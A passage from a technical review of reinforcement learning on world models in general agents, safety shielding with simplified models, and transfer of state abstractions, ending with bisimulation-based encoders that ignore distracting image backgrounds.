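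The average-case guarantee is limited because its error bound includes a term that is at least as large as the average regret and does not shrink as the goals get longer. In a world with 20 states, the average transition probability is 1/20, so a model that sets every probability to zero has an average error of only 0.05. The guarantee is therefore informative in such a world only if the average regret is below 5%.

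### Agents that do not know which environment they are in

In the theorems so far, the agent knows what has changed or faces only one environment. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that must work out from experience which of several environments, or domains, it is in. They prove that if two domains require different actions in the same state for the same goal, and the agent is close enough to optimal in both, its memory in that state must differ between the domains. How close it must be depends on how likely the agent is to reach the state, how soon it gets there, and how much a wrong action there reduces performance. The agent can use the same memory for domains whose differences never affect the best action.

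They illustrate this with ForkWorld, a corridor leading to a fork with one goal above and another below. The up and down controls work normally in one domain and are swapped in the other. The agent knows which goal to reach but not whether the controls are swapped.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers a window of three steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network that sees states | 75% |
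| Recurrent network that sees states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but knows the domain | 100% |

Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict the domain from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, their predictions were no better than chance for any agent, because nothing in the corridor reveals how the controls work. On later visits, the predictions were 97–100% accurate for the agents with memory and still 50% accurate for the agent without memory.

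The experiment supports the general idea but is not an exact test of the theorem. The theorem compares an agent with one that already knows the domain. An agent in ForkWorld has to guess the first time it reaches the fork, and a wrong guess leads to a detour, so no agent can be close enough to optimal in both domains. The theorem also does not explain why the agent without memory did so badly, since always choosing the same control would succeed half the time. Yamin and colleagues attribute the extra failures to conflicting training signals, which often left the agent wavering at the fork.

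Another theorem gives conditions under which an observer can decode the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory. The memory must contain enough information to predict the values of extra goals that test what happens on the next step, not just enough to choose the right action at a fork.

### What an agent may still leave out

How much an agent must keep depends on the range of goals and changes it faces, which explains the apparent conflict between these results and the case for simplification. The theorems on single problems allow an agent to discard most of what it observes, while the theorems on generalisation require it to keep an accurate model of the world. An agent with one reward can merge states that have the same optimal action values. *General agents contain world models* assumes a set of goals that tests every transition between every pair of states, so every transition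 that is not too rare matters to some goal.

An agent with a narrower set of goals needs to know less. If every goal in the empty hallway concerns only the distance along the hall, the theorem applies to the smaller MDP without the sideways coordinate. The agent must know how its moves change its distance from the exit, but it doesn't need to know its sideways position until some goal depends on it.

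Nayebi makes the same point in general terms: no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that none of its goals require. The causal-model theorem is similarly limited to variables that affect the utility, though these can include variables the agent never sees. For example, if a hidden fault in the sprinkler makes the lawn less likely to be wet, an agent must know about the fault to cope with changes in how often it occurs.

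Nayebi proves that even a complete transition model does not generally determine what *would* have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose that each of two drugs cures half of all patients. An agent cannot tell from these figures whether a patient cured by one drug would also have recovered with the other, but it does not need to know this to choose well between the drugs.

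A designer therefore has to specify the goals and changes an agent will face before deciding what it can safely ignore. The agent can ignore a detail that never affects the best action for any of them. This makes the theorems most useful for ruling out simplifications, because a simplification fails if even one goal or change depends on a detail it omits.

### How demanding the assumptions are

Few real agents meet these conditions. The causal-model theorem requires low regret under interventions on every relevant variable, both alone and in combination. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have partial causal knowledge, but their theorem does not determine which part.

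The goal theorem's proof needs only the bets that the observer uses, not every possible goal. With 20 states, five actions and 100 attempts per bet, the full procedure still covers about 200,000 goals. Low regret on a benchmark with a few hundred tasks does not guarantee that coverage, and later tests of trained models find large gaps in what the models have learned.

The bets in the theorem also prevent the agent from learning as it goes, because its first move commits it. The agent must already know how well a gripper works, for example, whereas a person could try the gripper a few times before betting. An agent that explores first and then adapts may do well in practice while starting with a much poorer model.

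The goal theorem also assumes a finite environment whose rules never change and in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The procedure depends on this because the agent has to return to the same state many times and repeat the same action. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file or breaks a vase cannot go back and try again. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a capable agent has an accurate model of irreversible actions, whose consequences are often the ones people most want to predict.

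## Safety proofs made on a simplified model

If an agent might not understand its irreversible actions, a designer can block the dangerous ones. *Shielding* does this with a small model, separate from anything the agent learns, that contains only what matters to a safety rule. A program uses this model to work out which actions could lead to a violation, and the agent may choose freely among the rest.

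*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to learning agents. In one example, a hot-water tank holds 100 litres. Each second, 0 to 1 litres flow out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to save energy, but it isn't told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The shield works without this information too, because its model covers only the water level and the valve.

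The program finds the dangerous actions as if it were playing a game against the environment:

1. It marks every state that breaks the rule.
2. It also marks any state in which every action could lead to a marked state.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing more to mark.
4. In each remaining state, it forbids the actions that could lead to a marked state.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres, so at 94 litres the tank might overflow.

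In another experiment, an agent learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The only information the shield used was whether a wall lay within 60 pixels on each side of the car. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an unshielded agent in a grid with lava learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule. However, a shield enforces only its own rule, so an agent that has learned the wrong goal can still pursue it in any way the rule permits.

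### What makes the small model sound

A shield's guarantee carries over to the real system if the small model allows every transition that the real system can make. If the model groups detailed states into cells, it must include a transition from cell C to cell D whenever an action can take the system from some state in C to some state in D. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) state this condition for grids in their paper on *Uppaal Coshy*, a tool for building shields. They also give the theorem that a shield for a grid that meets this condition is a shield for the real system.

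The simplified model must cover everything that any state in a cell might do, and it may also include transitions that never happen, so researchers call it an over-approximation. This requirement is looser than bisimulation because states in the same cell can behave differently. But the model supports only conclusions about what cannot happen, so it can't be used to estimate expected reward.

Consider a car driving towards a wall. It travels at its current speed for one second, and then either keeps that speed or brakes, which takes off 5 m/s. The model rounds distance into bands of 10 metres. It rounds speed into three bands: stopped, slow (up to 5 m/s) and fast (above 5 and up to 10 m/s). A sound model gives these results:

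- **Slow, within 10 m.** The car might be 3 m from the wall at 5 m/s, and would then crash even if it braked. This cell is unsafe.
- **Slow, 10–20 m.** Braking always stops the car in time. Keeping speed could take it into the unsafe cell, so the shield forbids that.
- **Fast, 10–20 m.** Braking could leave the car moving slowly within 10 m of the wall, so this cell is unsafe too.
- **Fast, 20–30 m.** Braking leaves the car slow and more than 10 m away, which is safe. The shield forbids keeping speed.
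- **Fast, beyond 30 m.** Both actions are safe.

A car that is 21 m from a wall and travelling at 10 m/s must brake. A second later it is 11 m from the wall, travelling at 5 m/s, and must brake again. It stops 6 m from the wall.

Now suppose the designer computes the transitions only from the midpoint of each cell. The model treats a fast car 20–30 m away as a car at 25 m moving at 7.5 m/s. If the car keeps its speed, it reaches 17.5 m, which the model rounds to 15 m. Braking then takes it to 7.5 m at a slow speed, which the model rounds to 5 m and 2.5 m/s. Braking again stops it with 2.5 m to spare, so the model allows the car to keep its speed at the first step.

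The real car, 21 m from the wall at 10 m/s, follows this advice and is soon 11 m away, still at 10 m/s. The shield now makes it brake, but a second later it is 1 m from the wall at 5 m/s, and it crashes. The calculation is correct, but the model it uses lacks the transition from "slow, within 10 m" to a crash.

Practical tools can introduce the same kind of error. For many systems, no algorithm can work out all the transitions exactly, so *Uppaal Coshy* simulates a limited number of points in each cell. Simulating more points makes a missed transition less likely but does not rule it out. Users can also test the finished shield statistically. The tool lets users omit variables, which it fixes at their starting values. This is harmless for a variable that only records costs, but a braking model that fixes a lorry's load at zero could be unsound once the lorry is loaded.

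### What caution costs

A shield built on a sound model can still forbid many harmless actions. The table shows how far from the wall the shield makes the car brake when we change only the width of the distance bands.

| Width of bands | Fast car must brake within | Slow car must brake within |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 25 m | 10 m |
| 10 m | 30 m | 20 m |
| 20 m | 60 m | 40 m |

A car at 10 m/s must start braking by 25 m, so the narrowest bands don't make it brake earlier than necessary. A car at 6 m/s could wait until 13 m, but it has to brake sooner because the model doesn't distinguish it from a faster car. With 20-metre bands, the car can never stop less than 15 m from the wall, however long it trains.

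Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as its model allows. Whenever it forbids an action, that action could lead to a violation in some system consistent with the model. Allowing more actions therefore requires a more precise model, which can be much larger. In a problem with six variables, halving the width of the bands that divide each variable multiplies the number of grid cells by 64. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) instead changes the coordinates in which the grid is drawn, and argues that many practical systems will need this.

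### Allowing a small risk

The shields described so far forbid any action that might eventually lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. If a robot's wheels can always slip, such a shield may forbid almost every action. A probabilistic shield instead aims to keep the chance of a violation below a limit.

The most common kind of shield checks each action separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not guarantee safety. In one of its examples, the last step has an unavoidable 10% risk, and each of two earlier steps offers an action that carries its own 10% risk. Taking one of these actions brings the total risk to 19%, and taking both brings it to about 27%. If the limit is 20%, the agent can take either action but not both, so the shield needs a record of the first step to decide what to allow at the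 second.

Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, even one with perfect memory and an exact model, can always guarantee a probabilistic limit and also allow every policy that meets it. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a fatal action, and the probability of disaster may be at most 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room meets this limit, while a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. The shield can observe only the room the agent has entered, not what the agent would have done in the other. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, it allows the policy that always ends in disaster, and if it forbids the action in either room, it blocks a policy that meets the limit.

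### Learning the task around a known safety model

*AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives the agent an exact model of the dynamics that affect safety and lets it learn everything else. The agent must keep its expected total penalty for unsafe behaviour below a limit. Because this limit applies to the average over many attempts, a single attempt may exceed it.

The safety model merges states by the bisimulation rule, with costs in place of rewards. For instance, if a robot arm must not overheat, the model needs to track the arm's recent movements but not the object it is reaching for.

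One of their test problems shows why the agent must also learn the details that the safety model leaves out. The agent reaches state A with probability 0.9 and state B with probability 0.1. Action *a* has a cost of 1 in both states but gives a reward of 1 only in A. Action *b* has no cost and gives a reward of 1 only in B. The expected cost must not exceed 0.1.

The safety model merges A and B because their costs are the same. An agent that plans with this model alone must behave the same way in both states. It can choose *a* 10% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.18. A better policy always chooses *b* in B and chooses *a* one time in nine in A, which gives an expected reward of 0.2 for the same expected cost. But an agent can find that policy only if it knows how often it reaches A. If it believes the probability of reaching A is 0.8, it will choose *a* there 12.5% of the time, and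 its real expected cost will be 0.1125.

AlwaysSafe starts with the cautious policy and uses its experience to narrow down the set of possible full models. It adopts a more detailed policy only if that policy meets the limit under every model still in the set. The best version of the algorithm plans with a stricter limit when necessary, so that its policy passes this test. In two small problems, this version reached the best permitted reward without exceeding the limit. In a third problem, a walk beside a cliff, the simplified model could not leave out any variables because they all affected the cost.

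### When the safety model has to be learned

Designers often don't know the probabilities that a safety model needs. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each probability from samples and build a shield that is safe for the worst values in those ranges. In their experiments, these shields kept to the safety limit, while shields built from single best estimates often broke it when there were only a small or moderate number of samples. With too little data, the ranges were so wide that the method could not produce a shield.

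Data alone cannot establish soundness, because a transition that has never occurred may still be possible. A transition with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in a thousand trials. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability.

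An agent that learns the probabilities while it acts has a further problem. The shield may forbid an action only because there is too little data about it, and the ban then prevents the agent from collecting more. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent ignore the shield and act at random 5% of the time, which gives up some safety during training. They measured the effects in a task where the agent collects rewards near a dangerous gravity well:

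| Shield | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Built from learned probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The learned shield was about as safe as the one with perfect information, but the agent earned less than half as much.

The shield checks only a limited number of steps ahead, which is also a simplification. In another test from the same paper, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With a shield that checked 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, compared with none when the shield checked 100 steps ahead.

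### When the environment breaks the model

A new environment can make a sound model unsound. Suppose the road is wet and braking takes off only 2.5 m/s each second. The car at 21 m and 10 m/s brakes as the shield requires. After one second it is 11 m from the wall at 7.5 m/s, after two it is 3.5 m away at 5 m/s, and then it crashes. Adding the new transitions to the model would make it sound again, but with the same speed bands the shield would block all movement. A slow car that brakes can now still be slow a second later, so in the model it might keep rolling until it hits the wall. The designer would also need to make the speed bands narrower.

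The original method does not guarantee safety when the environment behaves in ways the model doesn't allow. Alshiekh and colleagues' game counts any such behaviour as a win for the agent, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. After that, the shield has no basis for blocking any action.

One remedy is to allow for certain changes in advance. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) leaves unknown numbers in the equation that relates a vehicle's commanded acceleration to its actual acceleration. The shield estimates them from noisy measurements as the vehicle moves, so it can become less cautious as its estimates improve. This would help on a wet road, provided the equation still had the right form. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) handles changes in the safety rule, such as those needed when a robot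 discovers new obstacles. It prepares for a set of possible rules beforehand, because computing a new shield could take too long.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) presents a method that infers how the dynamics have changed and allows for errors in its predictions. Its theorem is weaker than the classical guarantee because it bounds only the average rate of unsafe behaviour and assumes that prediction errors stay within their estimated range with a chosen probability.

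In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) repair the model after it fails. In their example, a pump must run when the water in a mine is high and must stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, a checker detects this and pauses the agent, and a program looks for a weaker assumption that fits what happened. If no shield can enforce the rules under the weaker assumption, the program weakens the rules too. This is necessary if high water and methane can occur together, because the pump cannot be both on and off. The repaired shield then guarantees less than the original. The checker also detects only violations of written assumptions, so it would miss a change in something the model leaves out.

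## Experiments that reuse a simplification in a new task

The designer of a shield decides what its small model leaves out, whereas an agent that learns its own state abstraction chooses what to leave out based on the tasks it has already encountered. That abstraction may not suit the next task.

### Moving the goal in a three-by-three grid

*Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) uses a grid of nine cells that first appeared in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019). The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it earns a reward of 1 for entering the right column. If the attempt ends when the agent enters that column, "right" is the best action wherever it starts, so it could merge all nine cells into a single state. If it weights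 the cells equally, its model predicts a reward of 1/3 for moving right, because that move earns the reward in three of the nine cells, and 0 for every other action. The prediction of 1/3 is wrong in every cell, but the agent still chooses the best action.

Another abstraction keeps the column and ignores the row, which leaves three states. Its model predicts rewards exactly. For example, an agent that starts in the left column and moves right, down and right earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1, whichever row it starts in.

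If the goal moves to the middle column, the agent should go right from the left column and left from the right column. An agent with only one state cannot tell the two sides apart, and its model predicts 1/3 for both moves. If it settles on "right" and starts in the right column, it pushes against the wall forever. An agent that knows its column must also learn a new policy, but for only three states instead of nine.

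The single state is a *reward-maximising* abstraction, which keeps enough information to find the best policy for the current task. The three columns are a *reward-predictive* representation, which keeps enough information to predict the expected rewards of any sequence of actions. In the ranking of merging rules, reward-predictive representations are close to bisimulation, while a reward-maximising abstraction may merge states that have only a best action in common.

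The column abstraction transfers because it records only which cells are alike. The agent relearns the rewards, the moves between columns and the policy in each task. As in the empty hallway, this works only while a cell's row doesn't matter, so it would fail if the goal moved to the top row.

### Trying every abstraction

For several families of tasks, Lehnert and colleagues tried all 21,147 ways to divide nine states into groups. They scored each grouping on one task by how much reward the resulting policy earned and, separately, by how accurately the reduced model predicted the rewards of random ten-step walks. They then took the best 5% by each score and tested them on the other tasks in the family.

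One family consisted of column grids like the one above. The other consisted of 100 random three-state problems, which the researchers expanded to nine states. They used the same hidden grouping each time, so the same states were alike in every task, although the rewards and transitions differed. In both families, the abstractions that predicted rewards well in the first task led to higher rewards in the new tasks, on average, than those that had led to the highest rewards in the first task. The researchers tried every abstraction, so this result does not depend on how well a particular algorithm learns them.

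An agent that meets several kinds of task may need several abstractions. In the next experiment, each sequence had 20 tasks. One hidden grouping applied to about three quarters of them, and a second applied to the rest. The agent kept a library of abstractions, favoured those it had used often, and could add new ones. Across 100 sequences, an agent that judged abstractions by their reward predictions stored only two and used them in the right proportions. An agent that judged them by the value of the resulting policy needed four or five with the best settings, and stored one for almost every task with some others.

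Both agents could earn the maximum reward because they were given each task's full table of rewards and transitions and could build new abstractions without penalty. The benefit was therefore a smaller library rather than faster learning.

Reusing a simplification sped up learning when agents had to explore. Lehnert and colleagues built five tasks from two mirror-image mazes of 100 squares each. In each task, an irrelevant detail changed at random, either the light everywhere or the colour in half the maze. This doubled the number of states to 200. The agent saw only a number for each state, so it couldn't tell from its observations that two states were the same square.

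| Task | Maze | Irrelevant detail | Reward-predictive agent | Reward-maximising agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Light | Builds an abstraction | Builds an abstraction |
| 2 | B | Colour | Builds an abstraction | Builds an abstraction |
| 3 | A | Light | Reuses the one from task 1 | Reuses the one from task 1 |
| 4 | B | Light | Reuses the one from task 1 | Builds another |
| 5 | A | Colour | Reuses the one from task 2 | Builds another |

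The reward-predictive agent learned no faster than ordinary Q-learning in the first two tasks, because it had to explore all 200 states before it could group them. From the third task on, it identified which abstraction to use within a few episodes and learned faster. The reward-maximising agent kept up only in task 3, which was identical to task 1. Agents that carried over their successor features did worse than agents that learned new ones for each task.

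### From numbered states to images

An agent that sees images may never see the same one twice, so it cannot list its states in a table. Lehnert, Frank and Littman (2022), in *Reward-Predictive Clustering*, present a method that learns a reward-predictive representation from recorded experience:

1. It puts all the images in one group.
2. It trains a neural network to predict the immediate reward of each action, and separates images whose predictions differ.
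3. It trains another network to predict which group each action leads to, and separates images that lead to different groups.
4. It repeats the third step until the groups stop changing.

In the three-by-three grid, the second step would separate the middle column, where moving right earns the reward. The third step would separate the left column from the right column, because moving right leads to the middle column only from the left column. If the networks' errors are small enough, the method provably finds the smallest reward-predictive representation.

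The main test was a combination lock with three dials, which the agent saw as an image of three handwritten digits. The lock opened when the left and centre dials both showed 9. The right dial was broken and turned at random, so only the left and centre digits mattered, and the 1,000 combinations fell into 100 groups. The method found exactly 100 groups after discarding less than 0.5% of the data.

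The researchers then changed the lock and used new samples of handwriting. They compared three versions of DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. One started with random weights, and another with the weights it had learned on the original lock. The third kept the 100 groups fixed and learned only a final layer on top of them.

- **Swapped digits.** One action now swapped the left and centre digits, and the winning combination was 5 and 6.
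- **Reversed dial.** The centre dial turned the other way, and the winning combination was 7 and 4.
- **Left dial broken.** The left dial turned at random, and the centre and right dials both had to show 9.

Over 20 runs on each lock, the agent with the fixed groups performed best every time. Starting from the old weights was worse than starting from random ones, apparently because the agent first repeated its old behaviour and then had to unlearn it.

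The groups helped most on the third lock, which surprised the researchers because the groups ignored the right digit and that digit now mattered. The agent turned the centre dial to 9 and then kept turning the right dial until the lock opened, so it never needed to read the right digit. If it had needed to stop at 9 and press a button, it would probably have failed because it couldn't read that digit. A good score in a new task is therefore weak evidence that an abstraction has kept everything relevant.

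The method also has trouble with larger problems. It needs all its data at once, and it makes a separate group for every relevant pair of digits. A third working dial would increase the number of groups from 100 to 1,000, even though the dials turn independently.

### Merging by best action across several tasks

In *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*, Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020) merge states that share a best action, the loosest of the merging rules. Their abstractions transfer better than the single-state grid would suggest because they come from several tasks, and two states are merged only if their best actions agree in all of them. An agent trained on both versions of the three-by-three grid would have to keep the right column separate from the rest. The resulting two states would also be enough to reach a goal in the left column.

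Asadi and colleagues start with policies that solve the training tasks. They train a neural network to sort situations into a fixed number of abstract states from which it can predict those policies' actions. They then use the abstract states in tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action and so cannot handle continuous positions and speeds by itself. They compare this with a version of Q-learning that estimates values with a linear formula.

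In Puddle World, the agent crosses a square to reach a goal in one corner while avoiding two puddles. The researchers trained an abstraction with 81 states on goals in three of the corners and tested it on a goal in the fourth. Tabular Q-learning reached the new goal reliably after a few episodes, while the linear version never did. The choice of goals probably helped, because any three corners make all four edges of the square matter. A goal in the centre might need distinctions that none of the training goals required.

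The second test was Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The standard version gives extra reward as the craft approaches the landing pad. Asadi and colleagues trained the abstraction on that version and then removed the extra reward. No algorithm they knew of had solved the resulting problem from scratch. A Q-learning agent using the abstraction landed more than half the time after about 250 episodes, and four times out of five by episode 500. However, landing safely requires much the same actions in both versions, so the abstraction already contained much of the solution.

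The last test was Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The abstraction still worked when gravity changed from 9.8 m/s² to values between 5 and 12. The linear version also learned quickly, so this test gives no evidence that the abstraction was necessary.

### How much of a new task the old states cover

An agent can copy what it learned only where the new task resembles the old one. Vereecken and colleagues call this part of the new task the *transfer cover*. It contains every state whose abstract state also occurred in the old task. If 8 of the new task's 20 states are in the transfer cover, the agent can copy its old actions in those 8 and must learn what to do in the other 12.

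Merging more states increases the cover, but the merged states may need different actions. At the extreme, a single abstract state covers every task but forces the agent to behave the same way everywhere. Except in trivial cases, such as when the new task is part of the old one, no abstraction gives both complete cover and the best possible policy.

Vereecken and colleagues match states by their *outcomes*, meaning events that can affect reward in any of the tasks, such as picking up a key. Two states match if every sequence of actions has the same expected outcomes from either state. The copied policy is optimal in every matched state if outcomes earn the same rewards in both tasks and the agent gains nothing by reacting to chance events. Deterministic tasks always meet the second condition.

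An example shows why that condition is necessary. In two tasks, action *b* earns 1 and ends the attempt. In the first task, action *a* leads to a state where either action earns 1. In the second, *a* leads at random to one of two states. In one of these states, *a* earns 2 and *b* earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are reversed. Every fixed sequence of actions earns 1 on average in both tasks, so the starting states match. But an agent that observes which state it has reached can always earn 2 in the second task. An agent that learned to choose *b* in the first task, where all choices are equally good, will repeat that choice in the second and earn only 1. The definition of a reward-predictive representation also doesn't capture this difference, because it compares expected rewards for fixed sequences of actions.

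Exact matches between abstract states can be rare even when tasks are similar. Vereecken and colleagues generated 660 grids of six cells, with up to two obstacles in each. The grids had 2,544 states but only 370 abstract states, mostly because many grids differed only in where the agent started. Two other grids had the same start and goal, and the same route solved both, but they had no abstract states in common because the obstacles changed what some sequences of actions would do. Predicting outcomes only three steps ahead reduced the number of abstract states from 370 to 217. This allows more matches but loses the guarantee that exact matches provide.

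### Skills that look a few steps ahead

An agent can use these short predictions in its skills without limiting its whole policy. Two mazes may have no matching states but still contain the same corridor, and a skill for walking down it requires information only about what is nearby. Vereecken and colleagues therefore give each skill only predictions of the outcomes for the next few steps. The agent that chooses among the skills still sees the full state and can also use basic actions. It has to learn by trial and error when to start each skill, whereas symbolic planners can learn explicit conditions for when a skill will work.

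The researchers solved a set of training tasks, then searched for a small set of skills that could have produced the solutions. They tested this method in Craftworld, where an agent gathers wood and stone in a four-by-four grid and uses workstations to make a hammer. For each of 100 layouts, they extracted skills from the other 99 and measured how quickly an agent with those skills learned that layout.

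Agents with skills learned faster than an agent without them, even when the skills used predictions only one step ahead. Predicting three steps ahead worked best. At four steps, the agent did worse, perhaps because the more detailed predictions required more demonstrations. Adding skills helped up to a point, but each one also gave the agent another choice to learn about.

In Lightworld, the agent passes through a series of rooms, some of which it can leave only by finding a key. Skills did not help when there were two rooms, but they helped more as the number of rooms grew. With five rooms, the agent with outcome-based skills did better than an agent whose skills used hand-designed sensors for keys, locks and doors, and it was the only agent to earn a positive reward on average. In larger tasks, skills learned in two-room tasks worked almost as well as skills learned in tasks of the same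 size.

These comparisons favour the agent with skills, because its skills used a perfect predictor of what each short sequence of actions would do in the new task. The agent without skills had to discover this by trial and error. The comparisons also exclude the effort of solving the training tasks. The experiments therefore show that such skills can transfer when accurate predictions are available, but not that an agent would save effort if it had to learn the predictions itself.

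### Structure that the researchers build in

Small, hand-built tasks are well suited to showing that an abstraction can remain useful after the policy, rewards and transitions have all changed, because researchers know the correct grouping and can check whether the agent has found it. But they usually know the grouping because they built it into the tasks, as they did with the random tasks and the mazes with irrelevant colours. We therefore can't infer from the results how often tasks outside the laboratory share such a structure, or how hard it would be to find.

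Lehnert and colleagues also tested nine-cell grids with two possible goals and four arrangements of walls. Every cell's position could matter in these tasks, so no exact grouping existed. Abstractions that predicted rewards well still transferred better on average than those that had earned the most reward in the first task. With only three abstract states, the advantage shrank and neither kind gave an optimal policy. Some abstractions with six or seven states came close to optimal, but this was a much smaller reduction than the one from nine states to three in the column grids.

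## Experiments on ignoring irrelevant detail in images

In the combination-lock experiment, one of the three digits was irrelevant. A robot that learns from a camera has to ignore much more. To test whether it can, researchers train a simulated robot to walk, balance a pole or reach a target from images alone while a video plays in the background. They then switch to a video the robot has never seen and measure how much reward it still earns. Many of these tests use tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores run from 0 to 1,000.

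*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared seven learning methods on such tests. In its 14 image tasks, the background filled 93% to 99.7% of the pixels.

### Task state and noise

The tests assume that two hidden factors produce each image. The *task-relevant state* includes the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, and the *noise* might be the current frame of the background video. The next task-relevant state depends only on the current one and the robot's action. The noise changes independently of both and never affects the reward. Each observation must contain enough information to identify the task-relevant state, so agents usually see several frames at once.

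Under these assumptions, all images with the same task state are equivalent by the bisimulation rule, whatever their backgrounds. An *encoder* is the part of a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a *representation*. A perfect encoder would give the same representation to every image of one task state, and different representations to different task states.

### How an encoder learns what to ignore

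The simplest method trains the encoder only to help the agent earn reward. In soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, one network chooses actions and another estimates their values. Training reduces the errors in those estimates by adjusting both the second network and the encoder.

Other methods give the encoder an extra training goal, such as reconstructing the image from its representation. Echchahed and Castro explain that this can work badly with distractors, because the encoder may keep unnecessary detail when the important features fill only a small part of the image.

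A method called DeepMDP makes predictions that are closer to the task:

1. The encoder turns the current image into a representation.
2. One network uses the representation and the action to predict the reward.
3. Another network uses them to predict the representation of the next image. This is *self-prediction*, because the target comes from the encoder itself.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and both networks to reduce the errors.

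The two predictions correspond to the two conditions of bisimulation, which are equal rewards and equivalent next states. Self-prediction alone has a useless solution, in which the encoder gives every image the same representation, so the next representation is always easy to predict. Reward prediction rules out this solution as long as rewards vary.

A third approach trains the distances between representations. It uses a *bisimulation metric*, which measures how different two states are instead of only whether they are equivalent. The distance between states x and y is

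d(x, y) = max over actions a of [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ · W(x, a; y, a) ]

Here R is the expected reward, γ is the discount factor, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the possible next states from x and those from y. To calculate W, we match the two sets of next states by probability, to make the average distance between matched states as small as possible.

The formula is recursive, because W depends on the distances d between the next states. We can solve it by setting every distance to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly. Suppose one pose earns 1 on every step and another earns 0, whatever the robot does, and the discount factor is 0.99. The distance between them is 1 after the first update and 1.99 after the second, and it approaches 100. For two images of the same pose with different backgrounds, the distance stays at 0 after every update. Two states' optimal values never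 differ by more than the distance between them.

To train an encoder this way, a method takes two images from the agent's past experience and measures the distance between their representations. It then uses the two rewards and the next representations to estimate what that distance should be, and adjusts the encoder to reduce the difference.

In practice, these methods compare only what happens under the agent's current policy, because checking every action is impractical for a robot with continuous controls. This shortcut weakens the theory, and Luo and colleagues show that it can separate images that differ only in their background, even when the policy is optimal. Suppose two actions are equally good overall, but one gives more reward immediately and the other gives more later. An optimal policy could choose the first action with one background and the second with another. The immediate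 rewards would then differ, so the distance between the two images could be above zero.

Some methods also avoid calculating the Wasserstein distance by pairing next states at random. If a state can lead to two very different outcomes, two independent draws will sometimes differ, so the method gives the state a positive distance from itself. Echchahed and Castro point out that rare rewards cause another problem. An agent that has not yet found any reward has no evidence that any two states differ, so the encoder may give them all the same representation.

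### A comparison across 370 configurations

Luo and colleagues tested five methods that train distances: DBC, DBC-normed (which limits the size of the representations), MICo, RAP and SimSR. They compared them with SAC and DeepMDP, which do not train distances. The 370 configurations, each a task with a particular kind of noise, fell into four groups:

- **200 with numbers and added noise.** The agent received measurements such as joint angles, along with irrelevant random numbers. There were 20 tasks and ten noise settings.
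- **30 with scrambled numbers.** A fixed random formula mixed the useful numbers with the irrelevant ones.
- **84 with images.** Each of 14 tasks had six backgrounds: plain, grey or coloured photographs, grey or coloured videos, and random noise in every pixel. The same kind of noise appeared in training and testing.
- **56 with unseen backgrounds.** The same 14 tasks had four kinds of background, with different photographs or videos in testing.

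SimSR did best on most tasks with numbers, and RAP on most tasks with images. But the researchers kept RAP's published settings, which almost switch off its distance training, so its success is weak evidence that learning distances helps. SAC and DeepMDP did well on both kinds of task. DBC, which earlier research often used for comparison, was consistently the worst.

Random pixel noise was the hardest of the six backgrounds. Grey video, the usual test in this field, was not much harder than a plain background.

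Rewards alone do not reveal whether an encoder ignores the background, so Luo and colleagues also measured a *denoising factor*. They took an image and calculated its average distance from images with the same task state but different noise (call this S). They also calculated its average distance from randomly chosen images (call this D). The denoising factor is

(D − S) / (D + S)

If changing only the noise moves the representation by 1 on average, while choosing another image at random moves it by 3, the factor is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A perfect encoder has a factor of 1. A factor of 0 means that changing the noise has as much effect as choosing another image at random.

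### Testing the distance loss by itself

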